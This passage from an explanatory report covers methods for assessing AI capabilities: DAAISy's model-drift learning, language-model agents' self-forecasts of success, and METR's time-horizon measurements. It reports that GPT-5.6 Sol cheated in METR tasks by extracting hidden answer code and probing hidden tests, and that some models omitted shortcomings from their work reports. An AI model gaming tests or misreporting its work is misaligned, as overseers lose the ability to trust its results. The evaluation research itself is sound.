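QACE learns every model from scratch, which wastes effort if an update has changed only one precondition. Differential Assessment of AI Systems (DAAISy), a method by Nayyar and colleagues, starts from the old model and a few recorded runs of the updated agent. Each entry in the model describes how one fact relates to an action's preconditions or effects. For preconditions, it records whether the fact must be true, must be false or doesn't matter. For effects, it records whether the action makes the fact true, makes it false or leaves it unchanged. DAAISy marks the entries that may be out of date and queries the agent only about those.

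A newly gained ability is fairly easy to find. For example, if the updated rover collects a sample without its analysis instrument, that run contradicts the old model, and DAAISy can correct the entry directly.

A lost ability is harder to find. Suppose the updated rover starts at the rock with a half-charged battery and must collect a sample. It recharges first, then collects the sample. This run is consistent with the old model, which allows sampling with a full or half-charged battery. The new planner takes the changed rule into account, so the rover never makes a failed attempt that an observer could record.

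The assessor can still detect the loss if the rover always takes the fewest possible steps. The rover took two steps, but under the old model one would have led to the same final state, because sampling leaves the battery less than full in any case. Nayyar and colleagues define a loss of ability as an increase in the minimum number of steps between two states, including cases where the agent can no longer reach the second state.

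DAAISy compares the two plans and finds the first step where they differ. The old plan has sampling where the rover recharged, so either sampling is no longer possible in that state or it no longer has the same effect. DAAISy therefore marks all the entries for sampling as unknown. For the battery's role as a precondition, there are three possible rules:

| Possible rule | Recorded run: sampling with a full battery | Query: sampling with a half-charged battery |
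|---|---|---|
| The battery must be full | Succeeds | Fails |
| The battery must not be full | Fails | Succeeds |
| The battery level doesn't matter | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| **Result from the updated rover** | **Succeeded** | **Failed** |

The recorded run rules out the second rule. To decide between the other two, DAAISy takes the state in which the rover sampled successfully, changes only the battery level, and has the rover try again in the simulator. The rover completes none of its instructions and the state stays the same, so sampling requires a full battery. If the query had also moved the rover away from the rock, the failure would have had two possible explanations.

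DAAISy then checks the remaining entries for sampling in the same way, for example by removing the instrument. It does not need to query the agent about driving or taking photographs unless a recorded run gives a reason to.

A change that takes only a few words to describe can affect several entries. In the version Nayyar and colleagues present, the model has separate facts for a full battery, a half-full battery and a reserve, and each sample uses one level. The same update then changes five entries instead of one.

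### Six planning problems with artificial drift

Nayyar and colleagues tested DAAISy on six standard problems from the International Planning Competition. They used the standard version as the updated agent and changed it randomly to create the old models. DAAISy received one recorded run of ten actions for each problem, whatever the amount of drift.

They compared DAAISy with their group's earlier Agent Interrogation Algorithm (AIA), which does not use the old model and queries the agent about every entry. The table gives the average number of queries when half the entries had changed. For AIA, this is the number needed to match DAAISy's accuracy.

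| Problem | Entries in the model | Queries, AIA | Queries, DAAISy | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 20 | 15.0 | 6.5 | 57% |
| Miconic | 36 | 32.0 | 7.7 | 76% |
| Satellite | 50 | 34.0 | 9.0 | 74% |
| Blocksworld | 52 | 40.0 | 11.4 | 72% |
| Termes | 134 | 115.0 | 27.0 | 77% |
| Rovers | 402 | 316.0 | 61.0 | 81% |

The number of queries needed to assess an update rose with the amount of drift. AIA always produces a completely accurate model if it is allowed to finish, but DAAISy may not. DAAISy's models were nearly accurate for Gripper and Blocksworld with up to 40 per cent drift. When more than half of the entries had changed, accuracy was still at least 70 per cent in five of the six problems. When every entry had changed, it was at least 50 per cent in all six.

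If half of the entries have changed, an operator who keeps the old model and asks no questions still has 50 per cent of the model right. An accuracy of 70 per cent is a clear improvement on that baseline, but in a model with 402 entries it leaves about 120 wrong.

The measure also gives every entry the same weight. A rover model with 401 of its 402 entries correct is more than 99 per cent accurate, but if the wrong entry is the battery requirement for sampling, every mission planned with a half-charged battery will fail. An operator would learn more from a second measure, such as the share of planned missions that the updated agent can complete.

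Most real updates probably change far fewer than half of the entries, and DAAISy works best when changes are small. Real changes are also unlikely to be random. A new power-management program, for instance, might affect every action that uses the battery and nothing else. The experiments do not show whether such clustered changes are easier or harder to find. Nayyar and colleagues also do not say how much drift would justify starting from scratch.

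### What the guarantees assume

All three methods come with mathematical proofs, but each proof depends on assumptions that an operator has to check.

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Capability discovery | With unlimited random recordings, it finds every capability that the vocabulary can express | Actions always have the same result; the assessor can observe the whole state; the agent can move between any states that the vocabulary doesn't distinguish |
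| QACE | It finds the correct preconditions and outcomes, and its probabilities approach the true ones as the number of attempts grows | The vocabulary contains every relevant fact; the assessor can observe the whole state; the outcomes of an action are distinguishable in at least one state |
| DAAISy | The new model agrees with every recorded run and every query result | Actions always have the same result; the assessor can observe the whole state; the old vocabulary is still sufficient |

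The Zelda game illustrates the assumption about states that have the same description in the user's vocabulary. That vocabulary leaves out which way Link is facing, although some keystrokes work only when he faces the right way. The omission is harmless as long as Link can always turn round. If the game had a sword that could break permanently, and the vocabulary had no fact for whether it was broken, two states could have the same description even though Link could defeat Ganon in only one of them.

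DAAISy's guarantee is limited because a model can agree with every recorded run and still be wrong about actions that do not occur in any of them. Nayyar and colleagues prove that DAAISy's model becomes completely correct if the recordings contain evidence of every change, but the operator of an updated rover has no direct way of knowing whether they do.

### Changes that can escape the assessor

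Suppose the update also prevents the rover from taking photographs in low light, but the recorded run contains only driving and sampling. DAAISy would not query the rover about photographs, so the old entries would stay in the new model. The operator could record runs that together include every action, but an action may work in the recorded conditions and fail in others. She could also repeat a fixed list of queries about safety-critical preconditions after every update, even if no recorded run points to a change. The extra queries would reduce the saving but protect against the most harmful omissions.

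The search for lost abilities also requires an agent that can find the shortest plan on demand. Conventional planning software often has a setting for this, but an agent that follows a learned policy may not. If the agent takes a detour for a reason other than a lost ability, DAAISy will wrongly flag a loss. This false alarm only leads to extra queries, because the results will confirm the old entries. A missed loss is worse, because DAAISy never sends the agent the query that would have revealed it.

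Any of these methods can miss a change that the vocabulary cannot express. Suppose that after the update the rover can collect samples only above −20 °C, and the vocabulary has no fact for temperature. Two attempts from apparently identical states can then have different results, and no deterministic model can fit both. QACE would treat the difference as chance. If 60 per cent of its attempts took place above that temperature, it would report a 60 per cent chance of success, although temperature fully determines the result. A probability that first appears after an update may therefore mean that the vocabulary is missing a fact.

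DAAISy can also miss a change in reliability, because its model contains no probabilities. It cannot represent a gripper whose success rate has fallen from 70 to 50 per cent. An assessor could run QACE on both versions, but would need about 93 attempts with each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

Queries normally run in a simulator. Like the drone's simulator, it can differ from the real machine, for example if the manufacturer fits the rover with weaker motors but doesn't update the simulated ones. Querying the real rover would avoid this problem but could be dangerous, because the rover might try to sample with a low battery and end up stranded. Verma and colleagues leave the question of when an assessor can safely query a real system to future work. Because a model learned in a simulator may not match the real machine,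 it is a poor substitute for any official retesting that an update requires.

An agent that keeps learning while it works may change between the first query and the last, so the results may not describe any single version of it. An assessor could copy the software, question the copy and date the resulting model, but she would then have to decide how soon to repeat the assessment.

### Extensions to newer agents

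The Zelda method discovers capabilities but assumes that their results are certain, while QACE handles chance but must be given the capabilities' names. Verma, Karia and colleagues (2023) set out to discover capabilities and handle chance together in the workshop paper *Learning AI-System Capabilities under Stochasticity*. In *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities*, Bramblett, Karia and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to black-box systems such as foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many software agents.

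Bramblett and colleagues' method chooses its tests by Monte Carlo tree search, a technique that tries out many possible sequences and concentrates on the most promising ones. It then discards models that don't fit the results. The final model lists the system's capabilities, the conditions for using them and the probability of each outcome. Bramblett and colleagues prove that the learned models are sound and complete and that they converge. An assessor could learn one model before an update and another afterwards and compare them, but would lose the work that DAAISy saves by using the old model.

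Preconditions and effects can also help an agent check its actions. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) describes an agent whose actions are calls to software tools, for example to answer a request about the weather. A language model interprets the request, chooses each call and judges the response. Conventional programs build a planning model, search for the shortest plan and check every call before it runs.

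The agent in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* cannot observe whether the user is satisfied, so it instead tracks whether every requested operation has a call that it has verified against the request. The check before each call relies on the planning model, so it can be wrong when the model is out of date. For example, if a weather service starts to require a postcode but the model still lists only a city name as necessary, the check will approve calls that fail.

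Someone then has to notice the failures and correct the model. In *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (2026), the user starts this process by reporting a failure. One software agent links the failure to the capability concerned, and another proposes a change to the capability model. The system applies the change only after the user approves it, and then makes a new plan.

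This kind of report can reveal a change that does not appear in any recorded run, but the user may approve the wrong explanation for it. If a rover fails to collect a sample, the cause could be the battery, the instrument or the rock. Before approving a new battery requirement, the user could repeat the attempt in a simulator with a full battery and everything else the same. If the rover still fails, a low battery cannot be the whole explanation.

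## Language-model agents that predict their own success

An assessor tests a planning agent to find out what it can do. With a language-model agent, an operator can also ask the agent itself. Such an agent uses a large language model to choose an action, such as running a command or editing a file, then read the result and choose again. If the operator asks for its chance of fixing a software fault, it will produce a figure such as 85 per cent within seconds. Unlike the drone's forecast, which came from simulated flights that an engineer could inspect, this figure is generated text with no such simulations behind it. Researchers have compared forecasts made before, during and after the work with the actual outcomes.

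### Python tasks and paid contracts

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments with models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. In the first, the researchers asked each model to estimate its chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks in a single attempt, and warned it that failure would have serious consequences. They separately tested whether the model could solve the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them. Stronger Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones and seemed to rank tasks better, while the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

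The researchers switched off hidden reasoning because a model that reasons first could solve the task before forecasting whether it would succeed. The results may therefore not apply to models that can reason about a task before making a forecast.

In the second experiment, each model considered nine work contracts in a row. For each one, it estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined, and it could see how its earlier contracts turned out. An accepted contract earned the model $1 if its program was correct and cost it $1 if not. On average, half the contracts were solvable, so a model that accepted everything would break even, and one with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract.

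Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and made almost nothing. GPT-4.5 and the other Sonnet models also learned to earn more, but every model's average forecast stayed above 50 per cent.

Sonnet 3.5 earned more because it accepted fewer contracts, not because it got better at distinguishing solvable contracts from unsolvable ones. Suppose that 65 per cent of the contracts in the upper half of a model's ranking are solvable, and 35 per cent in the lower half. If each success earns $1 and each failure loses $1, the model breaks even by accepting every contract but earns an average of 30 cents per accepted contract by taking only the upper half.

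### A sensible decision from a wrong probability

An agent can take on a losing task because it misjudges its chance of success or because it ignores its own estimate. Barkan and colleagues found that agents' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, so the losses came mainly from inaccurate estimates.

If success earns $G$ and failure costs $L$, an attempt is worth making when

$$pG>(1-p)L,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{L}{G+L}.$$

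Suppose success on a task earns $1 and failure costs $3, so the agent should accept the task only if its chance of success is above 75 per cent. The agent estimates its chance at 85 per cent, but the true chance is 60 per cent.

| Probability used | Average result of accepting | Best decision |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's estimate, 85% | 0.85 × $1 − 0.15 × $3 = +$0.40 | Accept |
| True chance, 60% | 0.60 × $1 − 0.40 × $3 = −$0.60 | Decline |

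The agent accepts, which is the right choice given its estimate, and loses an average of 60 cents per task. With the experiment's equal stakes, the same error would do no harm, because the estimated 85 per cent and the actual 60 per cent are both above the 50 per cent threshold. Overconfidence loses money when the threshold lies between the estimated and actual success rates, which happens more often as failure gets more expensive.

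To test for rationality, Barkan and colleagues grouped each model's decisions by how much it had earned so far. For each group they looked for the probability that best separated accepted from declined contracts, and this cutoff accounted for nearly all the decisions. They also used it to measure aversion to risk. With cutoff $p_T$, current earnings $w$ and utility $u$,

$$p_T\,[u(w+1)-u(w)]=(1-p_T)\,[u(w)-u(w-1)].$$

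A cutoff of 70 per cent, for example, means that losing a dollar matters about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as much as gaining one. All the models were averse to risk, so a small drop in confidence could make them decline many more contracts.

This is reasonable evidence that the models use their estimates, though weaker than it may appear. Each model wrote its probability immediately before its decision, which encourages the two to be consistent. The researchers also fitted the cutoffs to the same decisions they then checked, and a model that accepts almost everything will fit a low cutoff regardless of why it accepts. Their other check, that utility rises with earnings, cannot fail, because both brackets in the equation have the same sign for any cutoff between 0 and 1.

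### Estimates during a software repair

The third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix a reported fault in a real software project. The agent could use its tools up to 70 times and gave a new estimate after each use. Barkan and colleagues expected the estimates to improve as the agent learned more about the task. Of the five OpenAI and five Claude models, only GPT-4o, the weakest, became substantially less overconfident. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident.

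The Sonnet models' AUROC, which measures how well the estimates rank successes above failures, rose at first and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would complete and slowly on tasks they would fail, so the gap between the two widened and then narrowed. Only four of the ten models ranked tasks significantly better after submitting their work than at the first step. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

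### Judging a finished solution

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had one agent attempt 100 harder repairs from SWE-bench Pro and another, built on the same model, estimate the first agent's chance of success. Before the attempt, the estimating agent could read the project but not run or change any code. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch. In another version, the researchers told it to look for bugs before estimating.

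| Model and true success rate | Measure | Before | After | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | AUROC | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| | Calibration error | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | AUROC | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| | Calibration error | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | AUROC | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| | Calibration error | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

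Kaddour and colleagues write that agents reviewing a finished patch were less well calibrated than agents forecasting in advance. Calibration error was clearly worse in review only for GPT-5.2-Codex. Claude's error hardly changed, and Gemini's fell, but Gemini's advance forecasts had been very poorly calibrated, with an average predicted chance of success of 99 per cent. All three models had a lower AUROC after the attempt, but with 100 tasks the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

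The suggested explanation is anchoring. An agent that has seen no solution has to think about what could go wrong, whereas a reviewer has a plausible patch in front of it. For one repair to a web browser, the agent forecast a 45 per cent chance of success in advance, because it did not know the exact name of a setting. The reviewer found the logic sound and gave 82 per cent, but the patch failed. Looking for bugs should weaken this effect, and in another case it lowered the estimate for a faulty patch from 85 to 25 per cent.

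The bug search improved calibration for all three models, but for GPT-5.2-Codex it lowered the estimates for good and bad patches by almost the same amount. Platt calibration, the curve-fitting method used for the wheeled robot, did this better and cut the calibration error to 0.01. With an AUROC of 0.58, though, the corrected forecasts must mostly lie close to the overall success rate and would rarely help in choosing between patches. Every method in the table had a worse Brier score than a constant forecast equal to each model's true success rate, which would have scored about 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude.

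Claude's average estimate fell from 58 per cent a quarter of the way through the work to 17 per cent at three quarters, below its true success rate. It fell by similar amounts in successful and failed runs, so the drop was little help in identifying failures. The contrast with the Sonnet models, whose estimates rose, may come from the set-up, since here a separate agent read the record of the work and was told to look for signs of confusion.

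In other kinds of work, an agent's final estimate of its own success can be much better. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on difficult research questions, most of which required long web searches. The agents' confidence in their final answers had an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with no more than 0.60 for their confidence halfway through. The agents often changed their line of search, so an estimate made halfway could refer to one they later dropped. The final estimate may be better than in coding because these agents can check an answer against every clue in the question, while a coding agent cannot see the tests that will decide whether its patch works. The 0.85 was also calculated across different questions, so it may partly reflect differences in their difficulty.

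### A hard task or a failing run

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this problem with two repairs to Django, a framework for building websites. The same agent tried each repair ten times, and succeeded nine times on the first and once on the second. A predictor could match these rates without looking at any run, by always giving the first repair a 90 per cent chance of success and the second a 10 per cent chance.

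The ten successes and ten failures form 100 pairs:

| Success from | Failure from | Pairs | Ranking | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First repair | Second repair | 81 | Correct | 81 |
| First repair | First repair | 9 | Tied | 4.5 |
| Second repair | Second repair | 9 | Tied | 4.5 |
| Second repair | First repair | 1 | Wrong | 0 |

The AUROC is 0.90 across both repairs but exactly 0.50 among runs of the same repair. An operator could use this predictor to decide which repair to give to the agent and which to a programmer, but not to judge whether the current run will fail.

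In larger collections of runs, very few of the pairs being compared come from the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that more than 99.93 per cent of pairs were runs of different tasks or by different models. When they compared only runs of the same task by the same model, programs that monitored the early part of a run had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.55. Stopping bad runs early saved resources only once the AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

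Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, reached a similar result with 147,002 recorded coding runs. They measured progress in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. After 20,000 tokens, about 88 per cent of the runs in their main collection had executed a test, but a monitor trained on such records ranked attempts at the same task no better than chance.

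Restarting also leaves the agent with fewer tokens and makes it explore the project again. If the budget is 75,000 tokens and the operator stops a run after 20,000, the next attempt has only 55,000. Letting the agent continue solved more tasks at a lower average cost in 216 of the 224 combinations of budget and stopping rule that Srinivasan and colleagues tried. Both studies used monitors that read the record of a run. Neither tested whether the agent's own estimate would do better, but their results give little reason to expect an obvious early sign of failure.

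### Training an agent on its results

If an agent's forecasts are poor, developers can train it to make better ones. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, a study from October 2026, did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The agent had to give its chance of eventually completing the task at every step. Besides rewards for other things, it received

$$r=1-(c-Y)^2,$$

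where $c$ is its stated confidence and $Y$ is 1 if the run later succeeded and 0 if it failed. An agent with a 30 per cent chance of success gets an average reward of 0.79 for answering 30 per cent and 0.43 for answering 90, so honest forecasts pay best.

Hathidara first trained the model on recorded runs in ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), TextWorld (text adventure games) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). The AUROC in this table compares every step of the successful runs with every step of the failed ones, across all tasks. The last column comes from a formula that uses only the step number and the length of the agent's output.

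| Environment | Confidence, untrained | Confidence, trained | Step number and output length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 |

Training clearly changed the forecasts, but in two of the three environments the formula ranked the steps better without using the agent's confidence. It can do this because failed runs last longer. If a successful run takes 10 steps and a failed run takes 40, three quarters of the failed run's steps come after the successful run has ended. A program that gives later steps lower scores ranks all of those steps correctly against the successful run's steps. It also gets half of the remaining comparisons right, so its AUROC is 0.75 + 0.125, or about 0.88. But it gives both runs the same score at step 5, when an operator would want to know which one to stop.

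The proportions in this example are realistic. In Hathidara's live tests on ALFWorld, 20.1 per cent of the untrained agent's runs succeeded, but they contained only 5.7 per cent of all steps, so failed runs were on average about four times as long as successful ones. Counting steps gave an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.740 for the agent's confidence. Over the first three steps alone, the AUROC for counting steps fell to 0.499.

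For the live tests, Hathidara trained the agent on its own attempts, with several versions of the reward. These are the results for the version with the largest early gain:

| AUROC on ALFWorld | What it compares | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, all steps | Any successful run with any failed run | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| Pooled, first three steps | The same, early in the run | 0.689 | 0.790 |
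| Between tasks, first three steps | Tasks, by their average confidence | 0.825 | 0.897 |
| Within a task, first three steps | Successful and failed attempts at one task | 0.606 | 0.661 |
| Within a task, same step number | The same, with run length removed | 0.633 | 0.667 |

Despite the apparent improvement in the last two rows, there is no good evidence that the agent learned to recognize a failing attempt, because the two columns cover different tasks. These rows include only tasks at which the agent both succeeded and failed. There were 20 such tasks before training and 15 afterwards, and only seven were in both groups. On those seven, the early AUROC fell by 0.09 (95 per cent interval −0.26 to +0.06). The agent did learn to recognize sooner which tasks it would fail, since the early gains in the pooled and between-task rows are statistically significant on shared tasks.

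On TextWorld, Hathidara reports a significant early improvement within tasks. But the trained agent's AUROC over the first three steps rose only from 0.476 to 0.506, so it still could not tell good attempts from bad ones. Training also made the agent state its confidence more consistently, and Hathidara could not separate this effect from that of the calibration reward.

Calibration improved more. On ALFWorld, the calibration error over all steps fell from 0.419 to 0.054, mostly from learning that success is rare. The early Brier score fell from 0.229 to 0.140, which is only slightly better than the score of about 0.15 that a constant forecast at the success rate would get.

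### Newer models

The newest models Barkan and colleagues tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hathidara trained only the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, and the larger model's gain in AUROC was too small to distinguish from chance. Others have since tested newer models, but on different tasks.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 unsolved mathematical conjectures that it had at least a 50 per cent chance of resolving. After they removed unclear and already solved problems, 87 remained. The model's average forecast was 61.7 per cent, but it resolved only nine, or 10.3 per cent. The AUROC was 0.714, but with only nine successes the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. Open conjectures are an extreme test, and a model that picks its own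 problems will tend to pick ones it has underestimated.

The gap was smaller for everyday computer work. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to predict their success on tasks that an agent completes by typing commands, such as configuring a server. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points on two sets of tasks. The other two models, both small, overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points.

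*Multi-step SWE* (2026) covers newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon, but it examines their final reports on coding work rather than probabilities. Opus 5.5 mentioned shortcomings in its reports on 68 per cent of the steps it had failed, Fable 5.1 did so for 52 per cent, and no other model did so for more than 37 per cent. In one run, Fable 5.1 wrote a web-page layout program that passed every test the model could see but sized some elements incorrectly. The visible tests included 2 for that feature, and the hidden tests included 22.

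### Safe uses of the forecasts

An operator can use these forecasts to decide which tasks to try first if a wrong choice wastes only computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of at least 75 per cent and 5 of the other 70. On ALFWorld, about a fifth of all runs succeeded, but the success rate was 36 per cent for the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence. The untrained agent already achieved this 36 per cent rate, and training did not improve it.

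The evidence does not support using an agent's forecast to stop a run early, to accept finished code without independent tests or to approve an action that nobody can undo. For decisions that depend on the probability of success, the operator should first replace the agent's figure with a success rate from her own records. If 60 of the last 100 tasks with a forecast near 85 per cent succeeded, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate is about 50 to 69 per cent. When a failure costs three times what a success earns, breaking even takes a 75 per cent success rate, so she should decline similar tasks.

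Such a correction applies to only one model and one mix of tasks. Suvarna and colleagues report that GLM-5.2 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88 per cent chance of success on a task involving login tokens. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. An operator who switched to Qwen3.5-9B to save money would see the same forecast and would need new outcomes to discover that the success rate had fallen.

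## Outside measurement of language-model agents

Before an operator has recorded any outcomes with a new model, she can look for tests that others have run on it, which don't depend on the agent's own forecasts. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, publishes a well-known series of such tests and revises it in public. METR summarizes an agent's ability as a *time horizon*, the length of task that the agent completes at a stated success rate.

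A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, so a two-hour time horizon doesn't mean that the agent can work alone for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### Timing the tasks and testing the agents

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. Its tasks came from two existing collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and a set of 66 new, shorter tasks. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the result. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the shortest tasks take a person about a second and the longest about 16 hours.

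METR measures a task's length by paying people with an average of about five years' relevant experience to do it as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that three people finish in one, two and four hours counts as a two-hour task. Leaving out failed attempts may make hard tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have needed longest are the most likely to give up.

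A larger error in the opposite direction probably comes from using contractors who have never seen the project before, since somebody who works on it every day would finish sooner. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

The agent then attempts each task six times, within limits on time and tokens. It works through a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and passes back the results. Before these attempts, METR tests the scaffold on a small separate set of tasks, so that it doesn't mistake a technical fault for a lack of ability. Afterwards, reviewers examine runs in which the agent may have cheated. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

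### Reading a horizon off the curve

METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with success depending on the logarithm of task length. If $t$ is the length and $h_{50}$ the 50 per cent horizon, the curve can be written as

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h_{50})^{k}},$$

where $k$ determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The 50 and 80 per cent horizons are the lengths at which the curve passes through those success rates. Since both come from one curve, anyone who knows the two horizons can recover the rest of it:

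$$k=\frac{\ln 4}{\ln(h_{50}/h_{80})}.$$

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025 and has since replaced several times, is a useful historical example. On the first version of METR's task suite, its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. These figures give a $k$ of about 0.585, so the odds of success fall by a third each time the task doubles in length. Episode 47 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI safety research, discusses what the 50 per cent horizon means.

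| Task length for a skilled person | Chance of success on the curve | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% | Extrapolated |
| 27 minutes | 80% | Reported |
| 1 hour | 71% | Calculated |
| 2 hours | 63% | Calculated |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | Reported |
| 8 hours | 43% | Calculated |

An operator who can accept failure on half of the agent's tasks could consider giving it tasks of nearly five hours, but according to the curve, that limit drops to about two minutes if she can accept failure on only one task in twenty.

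The two-minute figure is much less certain than the 63 per cent for a two-hour task. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of length. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's assumption elsewhere. But the curve for Opus 4.5 shows success falling from 95 to 79 per cent over that range. If success hardly changes there, the length at which it falls below 95 per cent could be well under or well over two minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, partly because it would need many more very short tasks. Faulty tasks would also matter more, since an agent that never made a mistake would still score only 99 per cent if one task in a hundred were broken.

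The 63 per cent also doesn't mean that each two-hour task has a 63 per cent chance of success. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, allowing three attempts per task would produce at least one success on 87.5 per cent of tasks. But if the model always fails on a third of the tasks, more attempts can't raise the share completed above about 67 per cent.

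### New tasks, a correction and a ceiling

METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 changed twice in three months, even though the version of the model was fixed. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and switched testing software. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, and most of the new values lay within the old confidence intervals. The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, with a narrower interval.

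In March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty in the curve fit that keeps the fitted values from becoming extreme. In its post on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that the correction lowered the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and had less effect on older ones. A 20 per cent cut would have brought Opus 4.5's horizon down to 4 hours 16 minutes. An operator comparing one model's January figure with another's April figure could therefore mistake the effect of the correction for a difference between the models.

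These revisions were small compared with the uncertainty about stronger models. To locate the point where an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs both tasks that the agent completes and tasks that it fails. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, completed some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March she considered that forecast much too conservative, though she does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

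Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice the one for GPT-5.2, which had appeared two months earlier. The uncertainty interval was so wide that nobody could tell whether progress had sped up or the measurement had become noisier. In its February progress report, METR (2026) said that the suite it had enlarged only weeks before was nearly saturated.

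METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, with a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" and a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are that long. An agent that completed four out of five such tasks could have a true success rate anywhere from about 28 to 99 per cent. The task lengths are also uncertain, because METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relies on estimates for the others. The result supports the claim that Mythos can do many tasks of up to 16 hours, but it doesn't set an upper limit on the length of task Mythos can do.

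In November 2026, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by *MIT Technology Review*, says METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. These additions raise the limit of what METR can measure, but open-ended tasks are harder to score, so METR can no longer leave all the scoring to a program.

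The series also has gaps. In August 2026, METR still listed no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Its policy is to publish an estimate for a public model once it is confident in that estimate, but it doesn't promise to test every release. An operator whose model is missing can use the figure for an earlier version, but she is then assuming that the update made nothing worse.

### Runs that break the rules

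A horizon also depends on what the tester accepts as success. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

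METR calculated the horizon using three rules. The second column of this table shows each rule applied to ten invented runs, in which an agent succeeds honestly in four, fails in three and cheats in three.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the invented example | 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 4 of 10, or 40% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
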